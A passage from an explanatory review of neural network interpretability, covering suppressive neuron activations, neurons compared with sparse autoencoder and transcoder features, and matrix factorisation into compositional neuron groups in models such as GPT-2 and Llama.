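|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
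| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches reduced the units' activation by about a tenth in the first two networks, whereas the least activating patches reduced it by 68 and 83 percent. If the least activating patches merely lacked anything the units respond to, they should have had about the same effect as random ones, so their content must suppress the units. In several cases, a unit responded to features of one dog breed and was suppressed by those of a similar breed.

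Models can rely on such absences. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. During training, they discouraged one network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". It still classified only 17 percent of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Discouraging both uses raised the figure to 43 percent.

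A search that keeps only positive differences misses neurons whose activation the concept lowers. Wilam's carriers, for example, exclude any neuron that a construct suppresses. The earlier rankings by absolute difference, or by the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, keep these neurons.

Changing the score isn't always enough, because the negative set must also contain whatever normally activates the neuron. The setter neuron activates only when setter fur is present, so it can respond to the absence of a spaniel only in pictures with such fur. If 1 percent of the negative images show setters and the neuron's activation on them is 1, its difference of means is only −0.01. Recording the weighted sum before the nonlinearity can also help.

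A neuron can also have a negative score without encoding the absence of the concept. For example, a neuron that responds to comments will have a negative score if the negative prompts contain more comments than the positive ones. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to add the concept to an input that already activates the neuron and see whether the activation falls. Hesse and colleagues tested only image networks, so the share of neurons in language models that encode an absence remains to be measured.

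### Neurons or learned features

If neurons respond to so many things, they may be the wrong unit to search. Superposition, in which a network spreads features across neurons, is one reason to think so, and sparse autoencoders try to recover those features. The higher separability scores above support using autoencoders, but the difference of means beat them at both detection and steering in AxBench.

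Arora and colleagues challenge the assumption that such features are needed to explain what a model does. Their experiment on verb agreement, described in the first section, also compared neurons with the features of an autoencoder eight times as wide as the residual stream. They looked for the smallest circuit that preserved the model's preference for the correct verb, and checked that removing the circuit destroyed it. They chose units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs for each of four sentence patterns.

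The result depended on how the researchers estimated each unit's importance. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The researchers then used RelP, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient computed on a version of the model whose nonlinear steps are replaced with linear approximations. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

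They also examined 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seemed to promote naming a capital. Changing its activation made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the examples.

These findings show which neurons a model uses for a task, not how selective those neurons are. A circuit of 200 neurons can account for verb agreement in four sentence patterns even if every one of them responds to many other things elsewhere. Sparse circuits can therefore exist despite superposition, and finding one doesn't show that its neurons have single meanings.

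Shabalin and Piotrowski tested both questions with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Neurons were about as easy to distinguish by their examples as transcoder features when the examples came from the highest activations, but did noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range. This is a reason to doubt that a neuron's highest activations show what it responds to at lower ones.

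Transcoders were also far better at matching specific phrases. For 75.6 percent of the 1,500 two-word phrases mentioned in the first section, a transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. The figure for neurons was 20.1 percent in a larger Gemma 4 model, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLP blocks into separate "experts".

Many transcoder features turned out to be near-copies of individual neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activity in the later layers of several models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature typically fired about a third as often as the matching neuron, in a subset of the same contexts. It thus acts somewhat like a threshold that keeps the clearer part of the neuron's response.

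Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that these features are the dependable part of a transcoder. When they trained small transcoders twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features matched neurons, but the share fell to 10,500 of 22,000 with a million features. Some of the other 11,500 may fall just below the threshold for a match, but others could be combinations of neurons that a list of single neurons would miss. In one example, the model represented "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, and some transcoder features isolated the colour by combining two to four neurons.

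### Learning groups of neurons by matrix factorisation

*Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* looks for such combinations directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collect a layer's MLP activations in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero

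Each column of Z lists the weights of the neurons in one group, and Y gives how active each group is on each token. The algorithm starts from random values and updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the error. It then keeps only the largest weights in each group and sets the rest to zero. Finding the groups requires no labels, but someone has to read the tokens with the largest entries in Y to work out what each group represents.

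Principal component analysis also breaks a table of activations into directions, but it subtracts the average first and allows components to cancel each other. Suppose three neurons have activations (3, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (3, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". The first component is (0, 0.71, −0.71), which separates the two days and gives no weight to the neuron that responds to both. Factorisation into two groups can return (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), both of which include the shared neuron.

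Shafran and colleagues found a similar arrangement for the days of the week in GPT-2. The groups for all seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases.

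How a ranked list should be read therefore depends on the negative set. A search for "Monday" neurons would favour the shared core, which responds to every day, if the negatives were random text, but only Monday's own neurons would stand out if the negatives were other days. Both lists would be partly right, and an overlap between the lists for Monday and Tuesday would reflect what the two concepts have in common.

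The groups also did well in tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. At steering, they outperformed sparse autoencoders in every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference of means. At detection, more than three-quarters of the groups were on average more similar to activations from sentences expressing their concept than to activations from neutral ones. This is a weak test because any positive gap counts as success, and each comparison used only five sentences of each kind.

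The largest factorisation in these tests had 400 groups, while public autoencoders have tens of thousands of features. With a few hundred groups for a whole layer, the method has to merge or leave out many specific concepts, unless the texts come from a narrow subject such as units of time. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited.
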